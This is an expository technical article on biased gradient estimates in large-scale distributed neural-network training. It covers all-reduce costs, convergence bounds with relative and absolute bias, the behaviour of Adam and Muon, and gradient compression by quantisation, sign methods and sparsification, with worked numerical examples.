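# Biased gradients in large-scale and distributed training

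## Training across many machines, and what makes a gradient biased

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until a measure of error called the loss is low. Each adjustment is based on the gradient, a vector that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases. Computing the exact gradient of a large language model is impractical because every adjustment would take a pass over the whole training set, so training uses estimates. An estimate is unbiased if its average, over all the randomness in it, equals the true gradient, and biased otherwise. Textbook training uses unbiased estimates, but training on thousands of processors often doesn't, because engineers compress, delay or round gradients to save time and network traffic, and each of these shortcuts can shift the average.

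### Gradient descent on random batches

The loss on a training set of n examples is f(x) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(x), where x is the vector of parameters and fᵢ is the loss on example i. In a language model, fᵢ is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next in a piece of text. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a short way against the gradient ∇f(x) using the update x ← x − γ∇f(x), where γ is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces ∇f(x) with the average gradient on a mini-batch of b examples, drawn at random for each step.

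Uniform sampling makes this estimate unbiased. If every set of b examples is equally likely, each example appears in a fraction b/n of all possible batches. Its gradient has weight 1/b within a batch, so its mean weight over all batches is (b/n) × (1/b) = 1/n, the same as in the full gradient. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, leave the proof as an exercise. For example, if a model has one parameter and four examples with gradients 1, 2, 3 and 6, the full gradient is 3. The six possible batches of two have average gradients of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The mean of these six values is also 3, although no single batch gives that value.

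Gradients from larger batches vary less. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is 3.5 for single examples here and about 1.17 for pairs. This matches the formula in Garrigos and Gower's handbook, where using a batch of b multiplies the variance by (n − b)/(b(n − 1)). When n is far larger than b, this factor is close to 1/b.

All of this depends on the sampling being uniform. If a fault in the data loader makes the fourth example appear half as often as each of the others, the sampled gradients average 18/7, or about 2.57, instead of 3, and more sampling doesn't correct the error. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) includes sampling with unknown probabilities among the sources of bias, along with compression and delayed updates.

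Language models are rarely trained with plain SGD. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second so that all parameters take steps of similar size. It also separately shrinks the weights a little at each step. Muon orthogonalises the averaged gradient of each whole weight matrix, which makes the update roughly the same size in every direction. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that Muon has become the main optimiser in the open frontier mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published recipes, though AdamW still handles parts such as the embeddings. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Both optimisers transform the gradient nonlinearly, so an unbiased gradient can still produce a biased step. In what follows, "bias" means bias in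 the gradient that reaches the optimiser.

### Splitting the work

The most common way to train across many machines is data parallelism. *SCAPE* (2026) describes its conventional form, in which every worker (usually one GPU) holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The workers then average their gradients before updating the model. If the shares are equal in size, this average equals the gradient that a single machine would compute on the whole batch, so data parallelism adds no bias by itself.

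The averaging step is an all-reduce, an operation that combines vectors held by different workers and gives every worker the result. In the simplest method, every worker sends its whole gradient to every other worker. With 1,000 workers, each sends 999 copies, which is why *The Life of a Token* (2026) calls the method simple but inefficient. The usual replacement is the ring all-reduce, which *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce* (Fazel, Burchard and Liebeherr, 2026) describes in two phases. N workers form a ring, and each splits its gradient into N chunks. In the first phase, each worker passes a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After N − 1 steps, each worker holds the finished sum for one chunk. In the second phase, the finished chunks travel around the ring in another N − 1 steps. Each worker sends 2(N − 1) chunks in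 total, or 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, which is less than two full copies however many workers there are.

A better schedule can't cut this traffic much further while still computing an exact average. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 proof that in any all-reduce at least one worker must handle this much traffic. Large savings have to come from sending something smaller than the full gradient or from sending it less often, and most of the bias in distributed training comes from these two changes.

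Waiting also slows training. A worker in the ring cannot start its next step until its neighbour's chunk arrives, so small random delays spread. In a mathematical model with identical workers and exponentially distributed delays, Fazel and colleagues found that the chance of a worker being idle during the all-reduce approaches 50% as the ring grows. Real delays are less random than that, and the same analysis covers milder cases. In practice, waiting is one of several reasons Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs used only 38% to 43% of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed. Failures are worse than delays, because one broken chip can stop every replica. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated chips that each fail about once a year. Ordinary data-parallel training spent 72% of its time on useful work with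 150,000 chips and 18% with 2.4 million. Letting the run continue on the surviving chips raised those figures to 88% and 40%.

A model too large for one GPU has to be split as well. Pipeline parallelism cuts it into stages of consecutive layers and puts each stage on a different device. The batch is divided into micro-batches, which pass through the stages in sequence, forward to compute the loss and then backward to compute the gradient, so different stages can work on different micro-batches at the same time. At the start and end of each batch, some stages are idle. With four stages and eight micro-batches, the forward pass takes eleven time slots and each stage works in eight of them. Engineers call the idle slots bubbles. Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, explain that no synchronous schedule removes them entirely. An asynchronous schedule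 does, by starting the next batch before the previous update has arrived, but the gradient is then computed on an older copy of the model.

### The cost of one synchronisation

A model with 70 billion parameters has a 140 GB gradient at 2 bytes per entry. In a ring all-reduce with many replicas, each replica sends about twice that, 280 GB, and receives the same amount. A fast data-centre network port carries 400 Gbit/s, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) converts to 50 GB/s, so one synchronisation takes 5.6 seconds. At 1 Gbit/s, a good office connection, it takes about 37 minutes. These times exclude latency, and a replica spread over several machines can reduce them proportionally by using several ports at once.

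Whether 5.6 seconds is long depends on how long the computation takes. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) simulates a model with 100 billion parameters and assumes 4.9 seconds of pure computation per step. By the arithmetic above, its gradient would need 8 seconds at 400 Gbit/s. In the simulation, ordinary data-parallel training needs 471.5 Gbit/s, slightly more than even a fast 400 Gbit/s port provides.

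*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports that training a 107-billion-parameter model over slow 1 Gbit/s links with plain all-reduce processed only 10.4 tokens per second. (A token is a word or part of one.) At that rate, a trillion tokens, an ordinary amount of training data, would take about 3,000 years. The paper's own system, which compresses what it sends and synchronises less often, reached 3,728 tokens per second.

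Participants who could join or leave freely trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over ordinary internet connections and earned rewards for the computing power they contributed. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 20 participants at a time, with limits of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. A plain ring all-reduce among 20 of them would have taken about five and a half hours per step. Instead, each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then sent an update compressed by a factor of more than 146, and communication took 70 seconds. Separate training and compression are both inexact, and the participants gave up the unbiased gradient of data-parallel training to make the run possible.

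### Bias against variance

Demidovich and colleagues write the expected squared error of a gradient estimate as the sum of its squared bias and its variance. The bias is the distance from the estimate's average to the true gradient, and the variance measures the estimate's scatter around that average. Scale affects the two very differently.

Suppose 1,000 workers each estimate one entry of the gradient. Their estimates have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a shared bias of 0.1, perhaps because they use the same rounding rule. For a single worker, the bias contributes only 0.01 to a squared error of 1.01. Averaging all the estimates reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √1,000, to about 0.03, but leaves the bias at 0.1. The squared error is now 0.011, and the bias accounts for about nine-tenths of it. A shortcut that looks harmless in a small experiment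 can therefore dominate the error in a large run, where big batches remove most of the noise. Averaging partly cancels biases that point in different directions, but workers that apply the same rule to similar data will probably have similar biases.

A biased gradient estimate can be harmless or even useful. An estimate that always equals half the true gradient is biased, but using it is the same as halving the learning rate. Demidovich and colleagues also point to compression rules whose biased version often works better in practice than the unbiased one, because an unbiased rule has to be random and the randomness adds variance. Whether bias does harm therefore depends on its kind, and judging that requires knowing what guarantees training has without bias.

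### What a convergence guarantee promises

A convergence guarantee is a theorem that if the loss and the gradient estimates meet certain conditions, then after T steps some measure of error is below a stated bound. The measure can be the gap between the loss and its minimum, the distance to the best parameters, or the size of the gradient.

Two conditions on the loss come up often. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. When L is small, the gradient at one point is a good approximation of the gradient nearby. With exact gradients, any learning rate up to 1/L is safe. A loss is μ-strongly convex if it curves upward in every direction at least as much as the bowl (μ/2)‖x‖². Such a loss has exactly one minimum, and its gradient cannot be small far from that minimum.

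With both conditions and exact gradients, Garrigos and Gower prove that each step multiplies the bound on the squared distance to the minimum by 1 − γμ. For L = 100, μ = 1 and γ = 0.01, the bound falls by 1% per step, or a thousandfold in about 690 steps. Mini-batch gradients add a term, 2γσ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the batch gradient at the minimum. More steps don't reduce this term, but it shrinks in proportion to the learning rate γ, which is one reason to lower the learning rate late in training.

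The loss of a language model is not convex, so the guarantees are weaker and cover only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point may be a local minimum or, as *Muon Converges under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) notes, a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. For SGD with a suitable learning rate, the handbook's bound on the smallest expected squared gradient during the run falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so taking four times as many steps halves the bound.

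These proofs use unbiasedness in one place, to bound the progress made per step. That progress depends on how well the estimate lines up with the true gradient. If the estimate is right on average, this alignment averages out to the squared length of the gradient, which is never negative. If the estimate is biased, the average can be negative. Demidovich and colleagues give the extreme example of an estimate that always equals −∇f(x), which has no noise but moves training in the direction that increases f.

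In a milder and more typical example, the loss is f(x) = x²/2, whose gradient is x, and every gradient estimate has a constant error of 0.1 added to it. Gradient descent then settles at x = −0.1, where the estimate is zero but the true gradient is −0.1. A lower learning rate only slows its approach to that point. If the error were instead a tenth of the gradient, it would shrink to zero as gradient descent approached the minimum.

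The error from computing a gradient on an outdated model shrinks with the learning rate. If the loss is L-smooth, a gradient computed at a distance r from the current model is off by at most L × r, and r is at most the total length of the steps taken in between. Under plain SGD, the error also shrinks as the gradients do. AdamW and Muon rescale their steps, so a small gradient does not necessarily mean a short step.

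| Source of bias | What the estimate replaces | Why engineers do it | Does the bias shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | The full gradient, with a shorter message | Less network traffic | With the gradient being compressed, for most rules; not with the learning rate |
| Local steps | Gradients at one shared model, with the change after several solo steps | Fewer synchronisations | With the learning rate; with the overall gradient mainly if workers have similar data |
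| Delay | The gradient at the current model, with one from an older copy | No waiting for slow workers or empty pipeline slots | With the learning rate; with the gradient under plain SGD |
| Outdated samples in reinforcement learning (training on a model's own scored answers) | Answers from the current model, with answers from an older copy | Generation and training run side by side | With the learning rate, except for mismatches between the two programs |
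| Low-precision rounding | Exact numbers, with nearby ones that need fewer bits | Faster arithmetic and less memory | Not reliably; at a low learning rate small updates can round to nothing |
| Clipping | Very long gradients, with shortened ones | Protection against sudden jumps | Gone once every batch gradient is below the limit; not with the learning rate |
| Unequal averaging | The mean over all tokens, with a mean of workers' means | Simpler code when texts differ in length | Not in general |

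## How bias changes a convergence guarantee

Some of the biases in the table above shrink with the gradient, and others don't. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020) proved in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* that a bias that shrinks in proportion to the gradient slows plain SGD down, while a bias that doesn't shrink can stop it short of a stationary point.

### A model with two kinds of bias

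Their model writes the gradient estimate as the true gradient plus two errors:

g = ∇f(x) + b(x) + n

The vector b(x) is the bias at the current parameters x, and n is random noise with an average of zero. Two inequalities limit their size, with E standing for the average over the noise:

‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ²

E‖n‖² ≤ M‖∇f + b‖² + σ²

The number m measures relative bias, which shrinks with the gradient, and ζ² measures absolute bias, which remains where the gradient is zero. Similarly, M measures relative noise and σ² measures absolute noise.

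The results require m < 1. If there is also no absolute bias, the bias vector is shorter than the gradient, so the average step still points downhill. At m = 1, the bias could cancel the gradient exactly and training would stall. The reversed estimate −∇f from the previous section has a bias of −2∇f, so m = 4. Since m compares squared lengths, m = 0.81 allows a bias nine-tenths as long as the gradient. Top-k compression of an exact gradient, which keeps the k largest of d entries, has no absolute bias and an m of at most 1 − k/d.

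### From one step to a whole run

If a loss is L-smooth, it rises above its tangent by at most a parabola:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Put in the SGD step y = x − γg, average over the noise, and the inequality becomes

E f(y) ≤ f(x) − γ⟨∇f, ∇f + b⟩ + (γ²L/2) E‖g‖².

The middle term is the progress from moving along the average estimate. The last term is the possible cost of overshooting on a curved loss. Since the noise averages to zero, E‖g‖² equals ‖∇f + b‖² + E‖n‖², which is at most (M + 1)‖∇f + b‖² + σ². A learning rate of at most 1/((M + 1)L) makes γ²L(M + 1) no larger than γ, so

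E f(y) ≤ f(x) + (γ/2)(−2⟨∇f, ∇f + b⟩ + ‖∇f + b‖²) + γ²Lσ²/2.

When the bracket is multiplied out, the products of ∇f and b cancel, leaving −‖∇f‖² + ‖b‖². Replacing ‖b‖² by its limit gives the modified descent inequality:

E f(y) ≤ f(x) − (γ/2)(1 − m)‖∇f‖² + γζ²/2 + γ²Lσ²/2

Without bias, this is the standard inequality for SGD. Relative bias reduces the guaranteed progress by a fraction m. Absolute bias adds a fixed amount to the bound at every step, however small the gradient has become.

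To cover a whole run, move the gradient term to the left and add up the inequalities for T steps. The loss after each step cancels against the loss before the next one, so the total decrease is at most F = f(x₀) − f*, where x₀ is the starting point and f* is the lowest possible loss. Dividing by T and by γ(1 − m)/2 gives

average of E‖∇f‖² over the run ≤ 2F/(Tγ(1 − m)) + γLσ²/(1 − m) + ζ²/(1 − m).

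More steps reduce the first term, and a lower learning rate reduces the second. The third contains neither T nor γ.

If ζ² = 0, the third term disappears and SGD can still come as close to a stationary point as desired, though it may need more steps. The number of steps grows by a factor of up to 1/(1 − m) without noise and up to 1/(1 − m)² when noise dominates. For m = 0.9, these factors are 10 and 100. These are worst cases. The half-length gradient from the previous section has m = 0.25 but needs only a higher learning rate to avoid the extra steps.

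If ζ² is positive, the guarantee has an error floor of ζ²/(1 − m). Relative bias raises this floor, to ten times ζ² when m = 0.9. After a finite number of steps, the other two terms fall to the level of the floor, and further training barely improves the guarantee.

The error floor caused by bias may not be visible for much of a run. Ajalloeian and Stich minimised a ten-parameter least-squares loss at a learning rate of 0.01, adding a constant bias of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient. The small bias affected the final error only when they added no noise. In the bound, bias outweighs noise once ζ² exceeds γLσ², so a bias with no visible effect at the start of a run can limit the error after the learning rate γ has been lowered.

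### Why the floor is real

Upper bounds are sometimes loose, but this one isn't. Ajalloeian and Stich constructed an estimate that reaches it exactly:

g(x) = ∇f(x) + ρ(x)b, with ‖b‖² = ζ² and ρ(x)² = 1 + (m/ζ²)‖∇f(x)‖²

Here the bias is a fixed vector b scaled by ρ(x). Its squared length is ρ²ζ² = ζ² + m‖∇f‖², the largest the model allows. SGD without noise can only stop where g = 0, which means ∇f = −ρb. Taking squared lengths gives ‖∇f‖² = ζ² + m‖∇f‖², so ‖∇f‖² = ζ²/(1 − m).

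The previous section's example, f(x) = x²/2 with a constant error of 0.1, is the case m = 0. Gradient descent stops at x = −0.1, where the squared gradient is 0.01, which equals ζ². With the constructed estimate and m = 0.75, it stops at x = −0.2, where the squared gradient is 0.04, four times as large.

A better optimiser can't remove the error caused by bias if it uses only the gradient estimates. For example, the estimate x + 0.1 could come from the loss x²/2 with a constant error of 0.1, or from the loss x²/2 + 0.1x with no error. The minimum is at 0 in the first case and −0.1 in the second, and the estimates can't be used to determine which is correct because they are identical.

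Reaching the floor also takes time, and Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *On the Limits of Biased Derivative Information for Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, proved how much. They considered absolute bias only, and algorithms that change a parameter only after some gradient estimate has had a nonzero entry for it. SGD with momentum is one of these. In the worst case, bringing the squared gradient down to the order of ε + ζ² takes on the order of

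FL/(ε + ζ²) + FLσ²/(ε² + ζ⁴)

gradient estimates. This matches the upper bound that Ajalloeian and Stich proved for plain SGD, so on the hardest losses momentum can improve the count by no more than a constant factor. The proof uses a loss whose parameters form a chain. Each estimate reveals at most one new link, and only with a small probability, so an algorithm has to work through the chain in order.

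### How noise turns into absolute bias

Absolute bias can come from hardware, without an adversary. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization under Persistent State-Dependent Bias*, studied analog chips that store each parameter as a physical quantity, such as the conductance of a circuit element. Electrical pulses raise or lower this quantity, but upward and downward pulses of the same strength usually change it by different amounts. At the minimum of the loss, the gradients of individual batches can still be positive or negative. They average to zero, but the changes they cause do not, so the parameters drift away from the minimum. They proved that SGD on such a chip approximately minimises the loss plus a penalty that grows with the gradient noise.

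Ordinary ways of processing gradients can also produce a nonzero average where the true gradient is 0. Suppose a parameter has gradients of −1, −1 and 2 on three equally likely batches, so its true gradient is 0. A compression rule halves every value smaller than 1.5 in size and leaves the others alone. The rule never changes a value by more than half, but the compressed gradients are −0.5, −0.5 and 2, which average about 0.33.

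Suppose a compressor with contraction factor δ acts on an unbiased mini-batch gradient with variance σ². Its squared bias is at most its average squared error, which is at most (1 − δ)(‖∇f‖² + σ²). This fits the model with m = 1 − δ and ζ² = (1 − δ)σ². A compressor whose bias is purely relative on exact gradients can therefore leave an error floor when the gradients are noisy. Larger batches lower that floor if the batch is averaged before compression.

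### A small gradient with a rising loss

The bound limits the gradient and leaves the loss itself free. Ajalloeian and Stich illustrate the difference with a version of the Huber loss, which is curved near its minimum and straight further out:

h(x) = x²/2 + 1/2 for |x| ≤ 1, and h(x) = |x| for |x| > 1

The minimum is at 0, and the slope never exceeds 1. The gradient estimate g(x) = h′(x) − 2 has a constant bias of −2, so ζ² = 4. To the right of 1, the true slope is 1 and the estimate is −1, so SGD moves right by γ at every step and the loss rises by the same amount. A lower learning rate slows this increase but doesn't prevent it. At γ = 0.01, a million steps raise the loss by 10,000. This is consistent with the theorem, because the squared gradient stays at 1, below the floor of 4.

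This happens only if the bias is larger than the slope of the straight part. With a constant error of −0.5 instead of −2, SGD would settle at x = 0.5.

A guarantee for the loss needs a condition that links it to the gradient. The usual one is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires some μ > 0 such that

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f*)

at every x. A high loss must come with a large gradient, so every stationary point is a global minimum. All strongly convex losses satisfy the condition, and so do some that are not convex. The Huber loss fails because its slope stays at 1 while its height grows without limit.

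Let Fₜ be the expected gap between the loss after t steps and f*. Substituting the PL condition into the descent inequality gives

Fₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − m))Fₜ + γζ²/2 + γ²Lσ²/2.

Each step shrinks the old gap by a fixed fraction and adds a fixed amount. Over T steps, the added amounts form a geometric series, and the result is

F_T ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − m))ᵀF₀ + (ζ² + γLσ²)/(2μ(1 − m)).

With μ = 1, γ = 0.01 and m = 0.9, the first term takes about 6,900 steps to fall by a factor of 1,000, ten times as many as without bias. The floor is now a loss gap of ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)). In the example with f(x) = x²/2 and an error of 0.1, where m = 0, the floor is 0.005, which equals the loss at the resting point x = −0.1.

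A loss with saddle points or poor local minima violates the PL condition, so for a language model the condition can hold at most in some region of the parameter space. The bound on the gradient applies more widely but is a weaker guarantee, because the gradient is also small near saddle points and poor local minima.

### Judging an estimate by its direction

Limiting the length of the bias excludes some estimates that work perfectly well. If g = 3∇f, the bias is 2∇f and m = 4, far outside the model, although dividing the learning rate by three repairs everything. Demidovich and colleagues therefore limit other quantities. Their assumption, Biased ABC, consists of two conditions:

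⟨∇f, E g⟩ ≥ b‖∇f‖² − c

E‖g‖² ≤ 2A(f − f*) + B‖∇f‖² + C

All five constants are nonnegative, and b now denotes a number, not the bias vector. The first condition, which concerns direction, holds with b = 1 and c = 0 for an unbiased estimate. A smaller b guarantees less of the progress that the true gradient would give, and c allows for misalignment. Once ‖∇f‖² falls below c/b, the average step may point in a direction that increases f.

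The second condition limits the length of the gradient estimates, and therefore how much harm overshooting can do. The term with A lets this length grow with the loss, which helps when each estimate comes from a sampled example. The gradients of individual examples can be large but nearly cancel when averaged, so the full gradient alone is a poor guide to the length of a sampled one.

The two left-hand sides are the quantities that appeared in the first averaged inequality of the SGD proof, before any assumption about the bias entered. For γ ≤ b/(LB), they lead to

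smallest E‖∇f‖² in the run ≤ 2(1 + LAγ²)ᵀF/(bγT) + LCγ/b + c/b.

The factor raised to the power T stays below 2.72 if the learning rate is at most 1/√(LAT). The floor is c/b. For g = 3∇f, the constants are b = 3, B = 9 and c = 0, so there is no floor. The largest allowed learning rate is then 1/(3L), which exactly corrects for the factor of 3 in g.

The model of Ajalloeian and Stich fits inside this one. Multiplying out ‖E g − ∇f‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ² and dropping the term ‖E g‖² leaves

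⟨∇f, E g⟩ ≥ ((1 − m)/2)‖∇f‖² − ζ²/2.

So b = (1 − m)/2 and c = ζ²/2, which makes c/b equal to the old floor, ζ²/(1 − m). Demidovich and colleagues converted seven other assumptions from earlier papers in similar ways, including the first, second and fourth below.

| Earlier assumption | What it requires | b | c | Floor c/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | E‖g − ∇f‖² ≤ (1 − δ)‖∇f‖² | δ/2 | 0 | None |
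| Bounded error | E‖g − ∇f‖² ≤ Δ² | 1/2 | Δ²/2 | Δ² |
| Relative and absolute bias | ‖E g − ∇f‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ², with limited noise | (1 − m)/2 | ζ²/2 | ζ²/(1 − m) |
| Minimum alignment | ⟨∇f, E g⟩ ≥ q‖∇f‖² and ‖E g‖ ≤ u‖∇f‖, with limited noise | q | 0 | None |

The general theorem covers more estimates, but its bound is weaker for noiseless estimates that satisfy the narrower model. For these, the number of steps it gives is proportional to 1/(1 − m)², while Ajalloeian and Stich's bound grows only as 1/(1 − m).

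Demidovich and colleagues also apply Biased ABC to batches in which each example appears with its own unknown probability. They give c = 0 for this scheme, but a small case shows that c sometimes has to be positive. Let the loss be the average of (x + 10)²/2 and (x − 8)²/2, and let the two examples join a batch independently with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. At x = 0 the true gradient is 1, but the average estimate is −6.29. SGD drifts towards x ≈ 6.9, although the minimum is at −1. The assumption holds here with a positive c, and the guarantee then has an error floor, as expected when a data loader is faulty.

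### Adam and Muon

These theorems cover only plain SGD, and even there they don't cover every source of bias. For example, the error of a delayed gradient shrinks with the learning rate but depends on past gradients, so a bound based on the current gradient doesn't describe it well. The larger gap for language models is that optimisers such as AdamW and Muon rescale the gradient before using it, which changes which biases are harmful.

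Halving every gradient makes almost no difference to Adam or Muon, because their rescaling removes the factor. Other biases do more damage than under SGD, and m < 1 doesn't ensure progress. Suppose a gradient has one entry of 1 and 100 entries of 0.02, and a bias of −0.04 on each small entry flips its sign. Here m is only about 0.15. SGD is barely affected, since the inner product of gradient and estimate falls only from 1.04 to 0.96. Adam moves every parameter by a similar amount if the gradients stay steady, so its direction depends mostly on the signs. The large entry contributes 1 to its progress and the small ones subtract 100 × 0.02 = 2, so the loss rises. The same happens to Muon if these numbers are the diagonal of a weight matrix's gradient. With 10,000 small entries of 0.0002, a bias just 4% as long as the gradient is enough to make the loss rise.

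A descent inequality in *Improved Convergence Rates of Muon Optimizer for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) points the same way. One Muon step lowers the loss by at least

γ‖∇f‖ − 2√n γ‖∇f − C‖ − nLγ²/2,

where C is the averaged gradient that Muon orthogonalises, n is the smaller dimension of the weight matrix, and the norms treat matrices as long vectors. The error ‖∇f − C‖ includes bias, noise and the lag of the average. For n = 4,096, the factor 2√n is 128, so the inequality ensures progress only if the error is below 0.8% of the gradient's length. That is a worst case, and most errors will not line up so badly.

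Errors that arise after the rescaling are easier to tolerate. Muon's orthogonalisation is approximate in practice, and *Beyond the Ideal* (2025) analyses the resulting error in the update. Less precise updates need smaller steps, both in the theory and in the paper's experiments. *Convergence Analysis of Muon-type Methods with Inexact LMO in the Degenerate Case* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds only if the error stays strictly below 1, a condition similar to m < 1 for SGD.

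*Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues, 2024) proves a more direct counterpart to the SGD theorem for adaptive optimisers with biased gradients. It covers AdaGrad and RMSProp, two predecessors of Adam that also divide each parameter's step by the typical size of its past gradients. After n steps, the bound on the squared gradient is of order log n/√n plus a bias term, which stays constant if the bias does. The paper's general bound also multiplies the bias term by the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest scaling factors, so a tenfold spread across parameters can make the term a hundred times larger. A bias that fades quickly enough does not slow convergence. In a least-squares test with AdaGrad, a bias that shrank as n^(−1/4) left the convergence rate unchanged.

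*A Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Optimizers under Floating-point Quantization* (Tang, Li and Zou, 2025) analyses Adam and Muon with rounded gradients, weights and optimiser states. It assumes that rounding changes each number by at most a fraction q of its size. This bias is milder than the one in the example above, because rounding can't flip the sign of a gradient entry when q is below 1. In full precision, the bound on the gradient falls as T^(−1/4) for both optimisers, up to logarithmic factors for Adam. Keeping that rate requires the gradient's rounding error to shrink as 1/T for Adam but only as 1/√T for Muon. Adam's condition is stricter because its proof needs an increasingly long average of squared gradients, which amplifies the error. In tests on a language model with 26 million parameters, Muon also tolerated coarse rounding better than Adam.

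In practice, a number format's precision doesn't improve as the run length T grows. BF16, a common 16-bit format, always has a relative error of up to about 0.8%. This error is relative to the sampled gradient, which stays noisy at a stationary point, so the error doesn't vanish there. At fixed precision, Tang and colleagues can therefore guarantee only that training reaches a neighbourhood of such a point. They leave open why moderate fixed precision works as well as it does.

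## Compressing gradients by quantisation, sparsification and low-rank approximation

A compressor replaces a gradient with a vector that takes fewer bits to send. Its contraction factor δ, a number above 0 and at most 1, limits the damage. A compressor C has contraction factor δ if

E‖C(v) − v‖² ≤ (1 − δ)‖v‖²

for every vector v. At δ = 1 the copy is exact. With exact gradients on a single machine, the relative bias m is at most 1 − δ, so the bounds of the previous section allow plain SGD to take up to 1/δ times as many steps.

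We will compare the main methods using the vector v = (5, −3, 1, −1). Its length is 6 and its squared length is 36. Its four entries take 128 bits as 32-bit numbers.

### Quantisation

Quantisation sends every entry of the gradient, but less precisely. *QSGD* (Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues, 2016) showed how to do this without bias. The sender transmits the length ‖v‖ of the gradient v, along with each entry's sign and its size rounded to one of the evenly spaced levels 0, ‖v‖/s, 2‖v‖/s, ..., ‖v‖. If the size lies between two levels, the sender picks one of them at random, with probabilities that make the rounded size correct on average.

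With s = 2, the levels for v are 0, 3 and 6. The 5 becomes 6 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3, which averages to 5. The −3 is already on a level, so it stays the same. The 1 and the −1 become 3 and −3 with probability 1/3 each, and 0 otherwise. The most likely output is (6, −3, 0, 0), and the expected squared error is 6. With s = 1, only the levels 0 and 6 remain, and the expected squared error rises to 24.

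For a vector v with d entries, Alistarh and colleagues prove that the expected squared error is at most min(d/s², √d/s) times ‖v‖². With s = √d, this bound is ‖v‖². High levels are rare, so a code that gives low levels shorter codewords needs at most 2.8 bits per entry on average, plus 32 bits for the norm ‖v‖. With s = 1, a message has at most √d nonzero entries on average, but the error can reach √d times ‖v‖². For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, √d is 4,096.

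Practical versions reduce the error by splitting the gradient into buckets, each with its own scale. For 4-bit messages and buckets of 512 entries, the error limit is about 1.41‖v‖². With these settings, the image classifier AlexNet reached 60.05% accuracy, compared with 59.50% for 32-bit gradients, and trained about twice as fast on eight GPUs. With buckets of 8,192 entries, accuracy was 0.68 points lower than with full precision.

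An unbiased compressor whose expected squared error can exceed ‖v‖² has no contraction factor, but scaling down its output gives it one. Suppose the expected squared error is at most ω‖v‖². If the receiver multiplies the output by λ, the error is at most (λ²(1 + ω) − 2λ + 1)‖v‖². This bound is smallest at λ = 1/(1 + ω), which gives a contraction factor of δ = 1/(1 + ω). QSGD with s = √d has ω = 1, so halving its output gives δ = 1/2. Halving makes the output biased, but the bias is harmless because it only scales the expected gradient, as a lower learning rate would.

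Sign compression uses fewer bits and is biased. signSGD moves every parameter by the learning rate γ against the sign of its gradient, so each entry takes one bit. Without a scale it has no contraction factor, because the vector of d signs has length √d even when the gradient is tiny. A scaled version multiplies the signs by the average size of the entries. For v this average is 2.5, so the receiver gets (2.5, −2.5, 2.5, −2.5), with a squared error of 11. The method is deterministic, so sending v again produces the same error.

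Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, prove that for a given vector the scaled version has

δ = (sum of the entries' sizes)² / (d‖v‖²).

For v this is 100/144, or about 0.69. It falls to 1/d if only one entry is nonzero, and is about 0.64 for a long vector of Gaussian entries. When Karimireddy and colleagues trained the image classifier VGG19, it never fell below 0.13 for the vectors they compressed.

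Sign compression becomes more accurate when it uses more scales. *Biased Compression in Gradient Coding for Distributed Learning* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2026) describes a version that divides the entries into groups and sends one scale per group. With the groups (5, −3) and (1, −1), the scales are 4 and 1, and the receiver gets (4, −4, 1, −1). The squared error is 2, compared with 11 for a single scale.

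### Sparsification

Sparsification sends a few entries of the gradient in full and treats the rest as zero. Top-k sends the k largest entries in absolute value, along with their positions. Rand-k sends k entries at random positions, which sender and receiver can both generate from a shared random seed.

Top-2 turns v into (5, −3, 0, 0), with a squared error of 2. Rand-2 keeps each entry with probability 1/2, so its expected squared error is 18. Its average output is v/2, so it is also biased. Multiplying the output by d/k, here 2, removes the bias but raises the expected squared error to 36, the same as sending nothing.

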